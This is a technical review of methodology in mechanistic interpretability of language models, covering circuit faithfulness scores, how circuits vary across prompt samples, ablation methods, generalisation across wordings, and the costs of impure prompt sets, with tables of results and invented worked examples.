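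| | Full model's change | Circuit's change | Absolute gap | Faithfulness | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.500 | 0.480 | 0.020 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Prompt B | 0.001 | −0.019 | 0.020 | −19 | 20 |

In these invented numbers, the circuit misses the full model's output by the same amount on both prompts, but its unfaithfulness score is 500 times as high on prompt B because the full model's output barely changes on that prompt. The two scores average about 10. Dividing the circuit's average change by the full model's average change gives a faithfulness of 0.92, so studies that average before dividing largely avoid the problem.

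On one agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with 31 edges and rose to around 80 when the circuit could include more edges. The fluctuations remained when each prompt had its own circuit, so averaging over dissimilar prompts was not the main cause. In both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, prompts with a weak response from the full model tended to have high unfaithfulness but a small absolute gap.

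Small denominators account for only part of the variation. When the model responds strongly to a prompt, the most important edges contribute much more than they do when it responds weakly, while the minor ones contribute only a little more. A circuit with a fixed number of edges therefore captures a larger share of a strong response than of a weak one. The researchers call this selective contribution scaling and regard the variation as largely benign.

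That is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce the model's output, because a large relative error in a tiny response makes little difference. It is less reassuring if the weak responses are interesting, for example because they show where the model's ability breaks down. The argument also doesn't cover every report of uneven performance. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the worst failures of the indirect-object circuit, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which isn't divided by the size of the response.

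### Different edges, similar performance

Circuits with different edges might still do the same job. Makou and colleagues tested this on a copying task in which the model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and has to supply the target. They varied only how common the words were in the training data. Four conditions each used words from one frequency band, and a fifth, the control, sampled words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. For each condition, they made three datasets with newly drawn words. With five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits. They extracted each circuit from 1,050 prompts and tested it on 225 others.

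They used ACDC, the algorithm from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which goes through the edges one at a time. It replaces the activation on each edge with its value from the corrupted prompt and permanently removes the edge if the output changes by less than a threshold.

| Model | Jaccard, new draws from the same band | Jaccard, different bands | Share of circuit accuracy kept by edges found in all five conditions |
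|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% |

Drawing new words of similar frequency changed the circuit almost as much as switching to rarer or more common words. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits from the same frequency band. A researcher who found only one circuit for rare words and one for common words could mistake this sampling variation for evidence of two mechanisms.

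Performance was much more stable. Circuits were 99% to 102% as accurate on prompts from another draw in the same band as on their own draw. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. The researchers left the smallest model out of this claim because its accuracy on the task was only 30% to 67%.

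In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions keep only 14% of the circuit's accuracy (last column of the table). The circuit is therefore not just a fixed core plus useless extras. Many of the edges that change from draw to draw evidently do something useful, but other edges can do it instead.

This can happen when a model has redundant routes, A and B, that can each carry the information needed for the answer. If ACDC tests A first, B is still in place, so the output hardly changes and ACDC removes A. B is then essential, so ACDC keeps it. A slight difference in the measurements can lead ACDC to keep A and remove B instead. Even with unlimited prompts, ACDC might keep the same route every time, which would not show that the model has no other.

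Many of the unstable edges are also borderline cases. The researchers ranked all the edges by EAP-IG, which ACDC doesn't use, and divided each edge's rank by the number of edges in the circuit. Edges found in only one condition had a median ratio between 1.1 and 3.3, at or beyond the cutoff for a circuit of the same size. For edges found in every condition, the median ratio was 0.39 to 0.50, well inside the cutoff.

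In models above 70 million parameters, each circuit behind these results recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on its own band. EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered only 2% to 15% in models above 160 million parameters, so the unstable, inaccurate Llama circuits in the bootstrap study may not be interchangeable in the same way.

The accuracy figures also depend on a strict test that keeps only the selected edges. A more common and more lenient test keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. It raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions from 0.12–0.62 to 0.51–0.99, depending on the model. Under the lenient test, a fragment of a circuit could score almost as well as the complete circuit.

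### How strong is the evidence that the circuits are interchangeable?

Makou and colleagues found no reliable advantage when a circuit processed words from its own frequency band, but their test could reliably detect only advantages of at least 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, or about three to six of the 225 test prompts. The result is therefore stronger evidence against large specialised mechanisms than against small adjustments for rare or common words.

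Circuits did not always transfer well between bands. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to size, because the circuits for rare words have more edges and contain most of the edges in the others. In a second set of 75 circuits, for subject–verb agreement, the circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and the circuits for common words transferred better in four of the five models. That supports the researchers' explanation, although a circuit that loses 20 points on another band is only loosely interchangeable. In the agreement task, edges found in at least three conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

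A negative result is more convincing if the same method can find a difference that is known to exist. As a positive control, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, and a cue at the start of each prompt determined which rule applied. Under one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy the word after it. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the later attention heads damaged only the copying, and ablating the later MLP blocks damaged only the memorised answers.

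The same circuit search found a clear separation in all six. Circuits for the same rule had a mean Jaccard index of 0.789 across draws, compared with 0.211 for different rules. The circuits averaged 0.577 accuracy on the other rule's prompts, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing between the two rules' answers. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when one relies on attention and the other on MLP blocks. It is much less certain that it would detect two similar mechanisms that share most of their components in a large pretrained model.

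The search also kept or removed each edge at all token positions at once, so the circuits for rare and common words would look identical if they differed only in the positions where the model used each connection. An additional check found slight differences of this kind. The evidence for interchangeable circuits therefore covers the connections between components, but not everything those connections carry.

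### The prompts also supply the replacement values

Drawing new prompts can change the intervention itself, as well as the sample on which researchers measure it. Zero ablation always inserts zero, but mean ablation inserts the average activation over a reference set of prompts, and resample ablation inserts activations from corrupted partner prompts.

Suppose that a component's activation averages 2 on one kind of prompt and 6 on another (invented numbers). The mean is 4 in a reference set with equal numbers of both kinds, and 2.4 if 90% of the prompts are of the first kind. If the activation is 3 on a test prompt, mean ablation raises it by 1 with the balanced set and lowers it by 0.6 with the unbalanced one. The measured effect of ablating the same component on the same prompt could therefore change sign depending on the reference set.

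Random variation in the reference set causes a less obvious problem. For small changes, the effect of mean ablation on prompt i is approximately

Sᵢ ≈ gᵢ · (ā − aᵢ),

where aᵢ is the component's activation on that prompt, ā is the reference mean and gᵢ is the gradient of the output measure. If ā is too high by δ, every effect shifts by gᵢ · δ. Take an activation with a standard deviation of 2 and a reference set of 25 independent prompts, so that the typical error in ā is 2/√25 = 0.4. If each unit of activation is worth half a logit, all the measured effects shift by about 0.2 logits in the same direction. Testing the ablation on 10,000 prompts would not average this error away. It would not appear in a standard error computed from those prompts either, because they all use the same mean. To measure it, researchers have to draw the reference set again as well.

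Resample ablation avoids this if each prompt has its own partner, because the partners' peculiarities then differ and tend to cancel out. But it leaves more information in place. In the copying task, the corrupted prompt is the same as the clean one except that random words from the same frequency band replace the five repeated words at the end. Before that point, the two runs are identical, so ablating an edge there has no effect. From that point on, the replacement activations still come from words about as common as the originals.

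Miller, Chughtai and Saunders warned in 2024 that a circuit's faithfulness depends on the ablation method. Later experiments show that the size of this effect varies. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found the same 20 edges whether they ablated with activations from the corrupted prompt or with an overall mean. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the circuit error was 0.20 with corrupted activations and 0.19 with an overall mean, but 0.41 with a separate mean for each token position.

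The choice of ablation method also affects the evidence for specialised circuits. Makou and colleagues took edges found in only one frequency band, added them to the edges common to all conditions, and measured the gain in accuracy on each band. With resample ablation, the gain was 0.016 to 0.029 larger on the edges' own band, a small but statistically significant difference in all five models. With zero ablation, the difference almost vanished, and the researchers suggest that resample ablation had produced it. However, zero ablation also reduced the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, which left little room for a difference to appear.

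Mean ablation is a milder test, and the advantage was again not statistically significant in any model. In the three largest models, the estimated differences were 0.068, 0.069 and 0.048, all larger than with resample ablation. These estimates were too variable to establish an advantage, but they are only weak evidence against one.

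## Does a circuit found with one wording hold for others?

To test whether a circuit holds for other wordings, researchers have searched for the prompts on which published circuits do worst, rewritten the prompts, and traced a separate circuit for each prompt. Adding prompts built from the same templates can't answer this question.

### The worst prompts for three published circuits

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs of the circuit and the full model on three tasks, which were indirect object identification, docstring completion and greater-than. Their main test paired every clean prompt with every corrupted one, regardless of other differences between them. A second test used a million pairs that met the original, stricter matching rule, which required both indirect-object sentences in a pair to have the same place and object.

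| Circuit | Mean, any partner | Exceeded by 1 pair in 1,000, any partner | Mean, matched partner | Exceeded by 1 pair in 1,000, matched partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 10.81 | 0.59 | 3.85 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 9.46 | 1.38 | 6.06 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.63 | 0.08 | 0.46 |

Free pairing raised the indirect-object circuit's mean divergence almost ninefold. The researchers defend free pairing by arguing that Wang and colleagues never mention places or objects in their explanation of the circuit, so replacing information about them should do no harm. But a search with matched partners does not select for components that carry this information. In some failures, the circuit predicts a word that isn't a name. After "Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the model's top prediction is "Tiffany" and the circuit's is "them". The logit difference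 between the two names would not capture this error.

The indirect-object circuit did particularly badly with romantic objects. Six of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspect that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. However, the other four pairs are about a basketball, and the ten pairs contain only six different clean sentences. In all ten, the right answer is a name usually given to women, while the partner sentence contains only names usually given to men, so the replacement may have removed information about gender.

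The results with matched partners favour the romantic explanation. A kiss or a necklace appears in seven of the ten worst pairs, and the pattern in the names disappears. In all ten, the circuit wrongly repeats the giver's name. All ten sentences also contain "had a lot of fun at the", but the researchers do not report how often that phrase occurred in the sample. Because the list has only eight objects, the test can single out "kiss" and "necklace" but provides little evidence about romantic objects in general.

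For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst prompt pairs share the same corrupted prompt, a function whose arguments include "file", "filename" and "files". The circuit outputs "file" each time, although the word does not appear in the clean prompt. Because these failures share a corrupted prompt, they are closer to one observation than to seven. The researchers could not statistically confirm any explanation for the circuit's failures.

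The greater-than circuit held up better. In its ten worst pairs, its first choice was still the same as the full model's. Most of those pairs have a clean prompt with a late start year, such as 1694, and a partner year that ends in 01. Suppose that the model spreads its probability evenly over all the permitted endings. The clean prompt permits 5 endings (95 to 99) and the partner permits 98, so the divergence between the two distributions is

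ln(98/5) ≈ 3.0.

For a clean year ending in 20, which allows 79 endings, it would be only ln(98/79), or about 0.2. So the worst cases for this circuit were largely predictable from the task.

The reported sizes of these divergences call for some caution. One indirect-object pair has a divergence of 13.35, even though the model and the circuit both rank "Erica" first. A divergence that high would normally mean that the circuit gave almost no probability to the model's top answer.

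### When both names repeat

Wang and colleagues described the indirect-object circuit as a simple algorithm that finds all the names, discards any that repeat and outputs the one that remains. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues wrote prompts on which this algorithm should fail. Their DoubleIO prompts mention the recipient twice, for example by inserting "Mary was happy" after Mary and John go to the store and before John gives a drink. Their TripleIO prompts add another sentence about the recipient, such as "Mary sat on a bench."

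They generated 200 prompts of each kind and measured the logit difference in favour of the recipient.

| Prompts | Answer according to the algorithm | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Recipient | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | None, since both names repeat | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | Giver, if the most repeated name goes | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

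The full model did worse on the new prompts but still usually gave the recipient a higher probability than the other name. A logit difference of 2.12 gives the recipient 1 / (1 + e^−2.12), or 89%, of the two names' combined probability. The circuit did much better than the full model, whose behavior it was supposed to explain.

The reason is how researchers test a circuit. On ordinary prompts only the giver's name repeats, so in the published circuit the heads that detect repetition receive input only from the giver's second mention. Mean ablation cuts these heads off from every other position. On a DoubleIO prompt, the full model can detect that both names repeat, but the ablation leaves the circuit able to detect only the giver's repetition. The circuit therefore steers attention away from the giver, which always leads to the right answer. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking",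 after their label for the giver's second mention.

In the full model, one of the heads that steer attention divides its attention about equally between the second mentions of the two names, but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to the giver's second mention as to the recipient's. Adding more ordinary prompts would not have exposed this difference, because they never repeat the recipient's name.

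The researchers added 10 edges to the original 110 to restore the paths from the recipient's second mention. This lowered the circuit's logit difference on DoubleIO prompts from 2.72 to 1.62, or 77% of the full model's. On TripleIO prompts, 20 extra edges lowered it from 3.17 to 0.97, or 79% of the full model's. Both enlarged circuits use the same 26 heads as the original.

Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. The evidence for the heads is good because the researchers measured every head's effect again on the new prompts and the same ones stood out. The 92% edge overlap for DoubleIO is less impressive because they started from the original circuit and added to it. The original circuit also fails to account for the model's output on the new prompts, where its score of 2.59 is much further from the ideal of 1 than 0.90 is. The algorithm needs revising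 too, because it only counts repetitions and so can't explain the effects of name order. When both names repeat, the model performs better if the recipient comes first in the sentence, and one early head attends mainly to whichever name comes first.

### A separate circuit for each prompt

Name order matters even on ordinary prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduced ACC++, a method that traces a circuit from a single run of the model on one prompt. It needs no corrupted prompt for comparison, so differences between its circuits can't come from the choice of corrupted prompt.

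The method starts with an attention head that reads from a source token s at a destination token d. Before normalisation, its attention score is

x_d · Ω x_s = Σ σₖ (x_d · uₖ)(vₖ · x_s),

where x_d and x_s are the residual-stream vectors at the two tokens and Ω is a matrix of the head's learned weights. The right-hand side is the singular value decomposition of Ω, which splits the score into contributions from pairs of directions, uₖ and vₖ, with strengths σₖ. Each residual vector is a sum of outputs from earlier components, so the researchers can calculate how much each component contributes along each direction. They call such a contribution a signal.

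The researchers rank the signals by their effect on the head's attention and remove them from the top down until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit. They then repeat the process for the earlier heads that sent those signals. On indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits average 154 edges.

Franco and colleagues traced circuits for prompts from 15 templates, with the names in both orders, keeping only prompts that the model answered correctly. They then grouped the circuits by similarity, measured with the Jaccard index. GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two clear groups by name order, with no clear subgroups for wording. The circuits of Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, formed many smaller groups that followed the wording of the templates, such as whether a sentence began with "While" or "Then".

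Many heads in GPT-2's circuits still receive similar signals in both groups, but one of the main heads that copy the right name to the output receives very different ones. When the recipient is the second person mentioned, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. When the recipient comes first, the copying head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. This comparison treats two edges as the same only if they carry the signal along the same direction, so it can distinguish circuits made up of the same heads.

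The same distinction appeared across languages. In mGPT, a multilingual model, indirect-object circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. The circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts shared many components, but the signals between those components often differed. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.88 between circuit distance and the genetic distance between languages. That figure comes from only six language pairs, drawn from four languages, so it is suggestive at best.

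### Labels that depend on the text

To produce descriptions such as "second item in a parallel pair", the researchers found the passages in a sample of 10,000 documents where each signal was strongest, and a language model briefly described what they had in common. A language model acting as judge then tested whether each description fitted those passages better than random ones. By this test, 63% of signals in GPT-2 small had a meaningful description, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. But the test passages came from the same collection as those used to write the descriptions, so a description could pass and still be wrong for other kinds of text.

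Bolukbasi and colleagues had warned about this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the language model BERT, using several collections of text. A neuron's top sentences within one collection often seemed to share a simple theme, but the theme could differ in another collection. They attributed this partly to the narrow range of English that each collection covers. For example, a hypothetical neuron that responds to numbered lists might look like a recipe detector in a cookbook and a contract detector in legal documents. Adding more pages from the cookbook would make the wrong label look better supported.

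The random passages in the ACC++ test can catch a description so vague that it fits everything, but not one that fits only part of what activates a signal, which is the mistake Bolukbasi and colleagues described.

### Agreement prompts with almost no edges in common

Wu and colleagues found a sharper split in subject–verb agreement. They took 1,000 prompts from different templates, scored GPT-2 small's edges for each prompt separately, and kept enough edges to bring average unfaithfulness below 0.2. The circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost no shared edges between them.

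The templates differ in grammatical structure as well as wording. After "The teacher from the schools", the verb must agree with "teacher", so attention heads have to carry that noun's number forward. After "The teachers the parent", the next verb must agree with "parent", the last word the model reads, so attention heads don't have to do this. Of the 15 constructions in the set, each with a singular and a plural version, six put the noun that the verb must agree with last and nine put it earlier. This difference could explain much of the split, although the researchers did not test it.

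One paper tested whether a circuit found with one prompt works on another. Its example uses "The senators like to watch television shows and", which needs a plural verb next, and "The teachers the parent", which needs a singular one. The table gives the probability of correct verb forms minus the probability of incorrect ones.

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
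|---|---|---|---|
| The senators … | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| The teachers … | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

The "senators" circuit made the model favour the wrong verb form on the "teachers" prompt, but the "teachers" circuit gave a fairly good result on the "senators" prompt. The circuits have 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.126, so they share about 164 edges. That is far more than the 17 or so that two random selections of the same sizes from the model's roughly 32,500 edges would share.

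Wu and colleagues also found that circuits differed between templates for the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, and in Pythia-160M. But when they grouped greater-than prompts by the tens digit of the start year, the circuits changed gradually from group to group instead of forming separate clusters.

Training models to be sparse, with most of their weights set to zero, did not seem to make them use one circuit for every template, as researchers had hoped. On a coding task where the model has to close a quotation with the right kind of mark, the average overlap between templates' circuits (Jaccard index) rose from 0.306 to 0.342 as the number of nonzero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million. But ordinary dense models scored about 0.37, and the overlap between different tasks rose by a similar amount as the models became sparser. The templates' circuits still overlapped much more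 than random circuits of the same size, which would have an index of only about 0.03.

### Why did paraphrased prompts give such similar circuits?

Méloux and colleagues got a more reassuring result. When they paraphrased the prompts and searched for circuits again, the average Jaccard index between circuits was 0.799. They did this for the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, but not for agreement, because the agreement prompts were too simple to paraphrase. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the split that Wu and colleagues found in agreement.

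The figures for new datasets make a useful comparison, because they show how much circuits change without deliberate rewording.

| Task and model | Jaccard, new datasets | Jaccard, paraphrased prompts | Circuit error, paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Indirect object, Llama | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.16 |
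| Indirect object, Llama Instruct | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Across these five cases, new datasets averaged 0.75 and paraphrased ones 0.80, so paraphrasing changed the circuits no more than drawing new prompts did. The circuits may be robust to rewording, or the paraphrases may have been mild. It is hard to tell which, because Méloux and colleagues do not describe how they made the paraphrases.

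The two studies seem to disagree, though, on indirect objects in GPT-2 small. Averaging may explain much of the difference, because Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, while Méloux and colleagues averaged each edge's score over a whole dataset before selecting edges. In the invented example below, two wordings use completely different edges, and the search keeps every edge with an average score above 1.

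| Edge | Score on wording A | Score on wording B | Average, 50% A and 50% B | Average, 60% A and 40% B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used for A | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Used for B | 0 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The circuits from one A prompt and one B prompt share no edges, so their Jaccard index is 0. The circuits from the two mixed datasets each contain both edges, so their index is 1. If the paraphrased datasets each contained a similar mixture of wordings, the average circuit could be stable even if every wording had a different circuit. Averaging would not hide the difference if each dataset used a single wording.

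Circuit size also matters. Méloux and colleagues' indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small has 20 edges, so an index of 0.89 corresponds to replacing about one of them. Wu and colleagues used up to 6,000 edges for the same task and model, and average unfaithfulness was still above 0.2. All wordings could share a few very strong edges while differing in thousands of weaker ones. The studies also measure different properties of a circuit. The 20-edge circuit's prediction matched the full model's on 99% of the paraphrased prompts, but a circuit can do that without reproducing how strongly the model prefers the right name.

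Random differences between individual prompts can't explain the split in agreement, because circuits within each group overlapped well. The scoring method is also an unlikely cause, since Wu and colleagues' conductance scores gave circuits at least as stable under resampling as those from EAP-IG.

Differences in the type of rewording, the averaging and the circuit size could together explain most of the gap, but neither study separates their effects. To separate them, researchers would have to compare circuits for one set of paraphrases prompt by prompt, then averaged by wording, then averaged over the whole set, keeping the number of edges the same throughout.

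### Tasks, templates or functions?

One response is to study templates instead of tasks, a proposal that Wu and colleagues credit to Franco and colleagues. This avoids averaging over prompts that the model processes differently, but the right grouping depends on the model. Grouping indirect-object prompts by wording would divide them needlessly in GPT-2, and grouping them by name order would mix different circuits in Pythia. Franco and colleagues base the groups on the circuits and represent each group by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others.

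Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They doubt that researchers can find a comprehensive circuit for a task, because people can express it in countless templates, and they warn that steering a model through a known circuit may fail on unseen templates. The "teachers" example supports the warning, but the broader doubt is harder to justify, because many templates could share a circuit. Their 15 agreement constructions produced only two main groups in GPT-2 small. If further constructions kept falling into the same groups, a short list of circuits might cover most of the task.

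Wu and colleagues also suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This would base the definition on the model instead of human intuition. But every circuit would then generalise within its task by definition, because any prompt on which it failed would belong to another task. Researchers would also need a rule for how much two circuits may differ and still count as the same, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that no principled rule exists.

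Alternatively, different edges may do the same job, as they largely did in circuits for rare and common words. A low Jaccard index is then not a great concern, as long as each circuit works on the other's prompts. Researchers have to check this in both directions, because the index is a single number and can't show whether one circuit transfers better than the other. In the agreement example, one of the "senators" and "teachers" circuits transferred fairly well, but the other reversed the model's preference.

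## When is a larger, less pure prompt set better?

Some impure prompts don't engage the behaviour under study. They make the average effect smaller and noisier, and researchers can compensate by using more prompts. Extra prompts don't help if the impure ones are more common on one side of a comparison than on the other. The value of a larger, less pure set therefore depends on how its impure prompts are split between the two sides, as well as on how many there are.

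### What stray prompts cost

Suppose patching a component has an average effect of d on prompts that engage the behaviour and no effect on other prompts. If a random fraction q of the prompts don't engage the behaviour, the average effect over the whole set is (1 − q)d. The number of prompts required to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, so the mixed set must be 1/(1 − q)² times as large as a pure one to have the same power. With q = 0.2, matching 50 pure prompts takes about 78 mixed ones (50/0.64).

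Mixing the two kinds also adds variance. If the effects have a standard deviation of s within each kind, their variance in the mixed set is s² + q(1 − q)d², and

mixed prompts needed / pure prompts needed = [1 + q(1 − q)(d/s)²] / (1 − q)².

The table shows how many mixed prompts match 50 pure ones.

| Share of strays | Ignoring the added variance | If s = d | If s = d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62 | 67 | 84 |
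| 20% | 78 | 91 | 128 |
| 30% | 102 | 123 | 188 |
| 50% | 200 | 250 | 400 |

Prompts that don't engage the mechanism reduce statistical power the most, relative to a pure set, when the pure prompts give similar results. The filter in the animacy study removed about half the remaining pairs. Without it, the researchers might have needed four or five times as many pairs for the same power, but only if the discarded pairs really didn't engage the mechanism.

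A larger set restores the power to detect a component, but strays still shrink the average effect. If 20% of the prompts are strays, an effect of 2 logits averages 1.6 however many prompts there are. Researchers who know the fraction of strays, q, can correct for this by dividing the average by 1 − q. Those who only want to rank components can often skip the correction, because strays that engage none of the components shrink every average by the same factor.

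The benefit of varied prompts can outweigh the harm from strays. Suppose a set has 50 pure prompts, ten from each of five templates. If effects within a template have a correlation of 0.5, the set is equivalent to about 9 independent prompts for a claim about other sentence frames. A set of 50 prompts that each use a different frame, including ten strays, is equivalent to about 28 independent pure prompts when s = d. The impure set is better here, unless the claim concerns only those five templates.

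### Swapped labels and misleading cues

In a probe's training set, impurity often means a wrong label. Suppose the set has equal numbers of positive and negative examples, with average activations μ₊ and μ₋, and a random fraction q of each class has the other class's label. The average of the examples labelled positive is then (1 − q)μ₊ + qμ₋, and the difference between the two labelled groups is

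(1 − 2q)(μ₊ − μ₋).

If a fraction q = 0.2 of the examples in each class is mislabelled, the difference between the class means shrinks to 60% of its true size. It then takes about 139 examples per class to match 50 correctly labelled ones, ignoring the variance that mislabelling adds. At q = 0.5 the difference is zero. For any smaller q it still points in the same direction, so a difference-of-means probe with enough data finds the same direction as it would with perfect labels.

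Now suppose the labels are right, but some texts contain a cue, such as a final full stop, that shifts the activation by a vector c. If the cue appears in a share p₊ of the positive examples and p₋ of the negative ones, the expected difference becomes

(μ₊ − μ₋) + (p₊ − p₋)c,

where the averages now describe texts without the cue. The second term vanishes if the cue is equally common in both classes. Otherwise it remains, and more data only makes the probe more certain of the wrong direction. The numbers below are invented. The cue shifts activations by 1 unit and appears in 70% of positive and 30% of negative examples, and activations have a standard deviation of 1 along its direction.

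| Examples per class | Typical sampling error | Error from the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

The same reasoning gives a rough rule for patching. The mean squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its sampling variance. So a mixed set large enough to have negligible sampling error has a lower error than n independent, unbiased pure prompts only if its bias is below s/√n, where s is the standard deviation across the pure prompts. With s = 1 logit, the limit is 0.14 logits for 50 pure prompts and 0.03 for 1,000. But narrow coverage can bias a pure set too. If its average is 0.5 logits away from the average for other wordings, a large mixed set with a bias of 0.4 logits has the lower error.

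### Forty thousand sentences with fixed partners

Researchers can make a set larger without making it less pure by generating more matched pairs, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) did in *MIB* for a benchmark that compares methods of finding circuits.

| Task | Prompts | Source of variety |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 40,000 | Names and objects |
| Arithmetic | About 75,000 | Pairs of numbers, addition or subtraction, six templates |
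| Multiple choice about colours | 260 | Objects and colours |
| School science questions | 7,500 | Questions from an existing test |

Every prompt in the training, validation and test sets has fixed counterfactual partners, so competing methods are tested on the same pairs. For the indirect-object task, a private test set uses names and objects absent from the public data. This tests generalisation to new words, which is easier than generalisation to new sentence frames.

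The arithmetic set covers numbers much more thoroughly than wordings. Its designers enumerated the pairs of one- and two-digit numbers, so the choice of numbers adds little sampling error. But for a claim about other ways of phrasing a sum, the prompts from its six templates are equivalent to at most 12 independent prompts if the correlation within templates is 0.5.

With a large set, researchers can also tolerate some prompts that don't engage the mechanism they are studying. When models generated their answers freely, Llama-3.1 8B completed only 69% of the indirect-object prompts correctly, compared with 99% for the much smaller Qwen-2.5 0.5B. Even on the pessimistic assumption that the mechanism was absent from all of Llama's failures, researchers would need only about 2.1 times as many prompts for the same statistical power, and the set has 40,000.

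The science questions vary widely in content, but some of their paired prompts change only the letters or the order of the answer options, so a patch still traces a specific difference. Researchers need a capable model to use these questions. Llama answered 93% of the easier ones correctly, while GPT-2 small answered 3%. Mueller and colleagues chose the two multiple-choice tasks partly because few researchers had studied them, and warn that returning to the same tasks can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions".

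### A family of tasks with controlled variety

In *TinySQL*, Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025) built their own dataset because they considered existing collections of database questions too complex and noisy for interpretability. The model's task is to turn an English request into a query in SQL, a language for searching databases. The researchers varied the wording of the request separately from the difficulty of the query, which has five levels. The wording follows a rigid template, uses synonyms (such as "earnings" for a column called "salary") or is natural phrasing. There are nine sets of 100,000 examples. Natural phrasing is available only at the easiest level, because the researchers found its quality difficult to ensure.

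The rigid templates allowed a shortcut. Each prompt contains the request and a description of the database, and in the rigid version the same names appear in both places. When the researchers altered the names in one place at a time, they found that their smallest model copied table names from the description and column names from the request. It never had to connect a word in the request with a differently named column. The synonym version requires that connection, so in this case the more varied set was also the better test of the ability.

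The circuit search used 15 batches of 100 clean and corrupted pairs for each feature of a query and took the ten strongest edges from each batch. At the two easiest levels, it kept only edges that recurred in every batch, and at the third level, those that recurred in at least 80%. If the batches are independent, an edge with a 90% chance of making the top ten in each batch has a 21% chance of meeting the stricter rule and a 94% chance of meeting the looser one. The stricter rule produces a short list of dependable edges but will miss many that are nearly as strong.

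In the smallest model, the attention heads attached to the surviving edges recovered 75% to 98% of accuracy when the researchers ablated the other heads. In the larger models, the selected heads recovered only 5% to 10%, so they kept every layer containing an important head, which gave a much coarser result.

Harrasse and colleagues also trained the models on these tasks, so the prompts resemble the training data. This reduces the coverage problem within the study, but the findings are about specially trained models with at most a billion parameters.

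### Prompts written by language models

A language model can reword a question in ways that no template would, but someone then has to check that the meaning hasn't changed. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang et al., 2026) studies why a harmless rewording sometimes turns a model's right answer into a wrong one. One part of the study began with 746 generated rewrites of logical reading questions. An AI review approved 707 of them, which the paper calls "AI-screen-passed rewrites, not certified semantic equivalents".

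The researchers measured the effect of a purity filter on an older set of rewrites. They had a score, based on Qwen3-32B's internal activity, that predicts which rewrites will make the model fail. They then had an AI system judge whether each rewrite preserved the original task.

| Rewrites | Number | Failures | Failure rate | AUROC of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 504 | 40 | 7.9% | 0.957 |
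| Approved | 221 | 19 | 8.6% | 0.953 |
| Rejected | 283 | 21 | 7.4% | 0.961 |

The filter discarded more than half the data and barely changed the result. The rejected rewrites failed slightly less often than the ones it kept, whereas they should have failed more often if changes to the task had been producing spurious failures. The impurity apparently behaved like random noise. When failures are this rare, an AUROC's precision depends mainly on how many there are, so halving them makes its standard error roughly 1.45 times as large. The unfiltered set was probably better for this purpose.

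The evidence is limited because the score was fitted on data that included these rewrites, the AI judgements were preliminary, and about 20 failures in each group may be too few to reveal a moderate difference. The judgements were also crude, since the AI rejected every example of three of the six kinds of rewrite.

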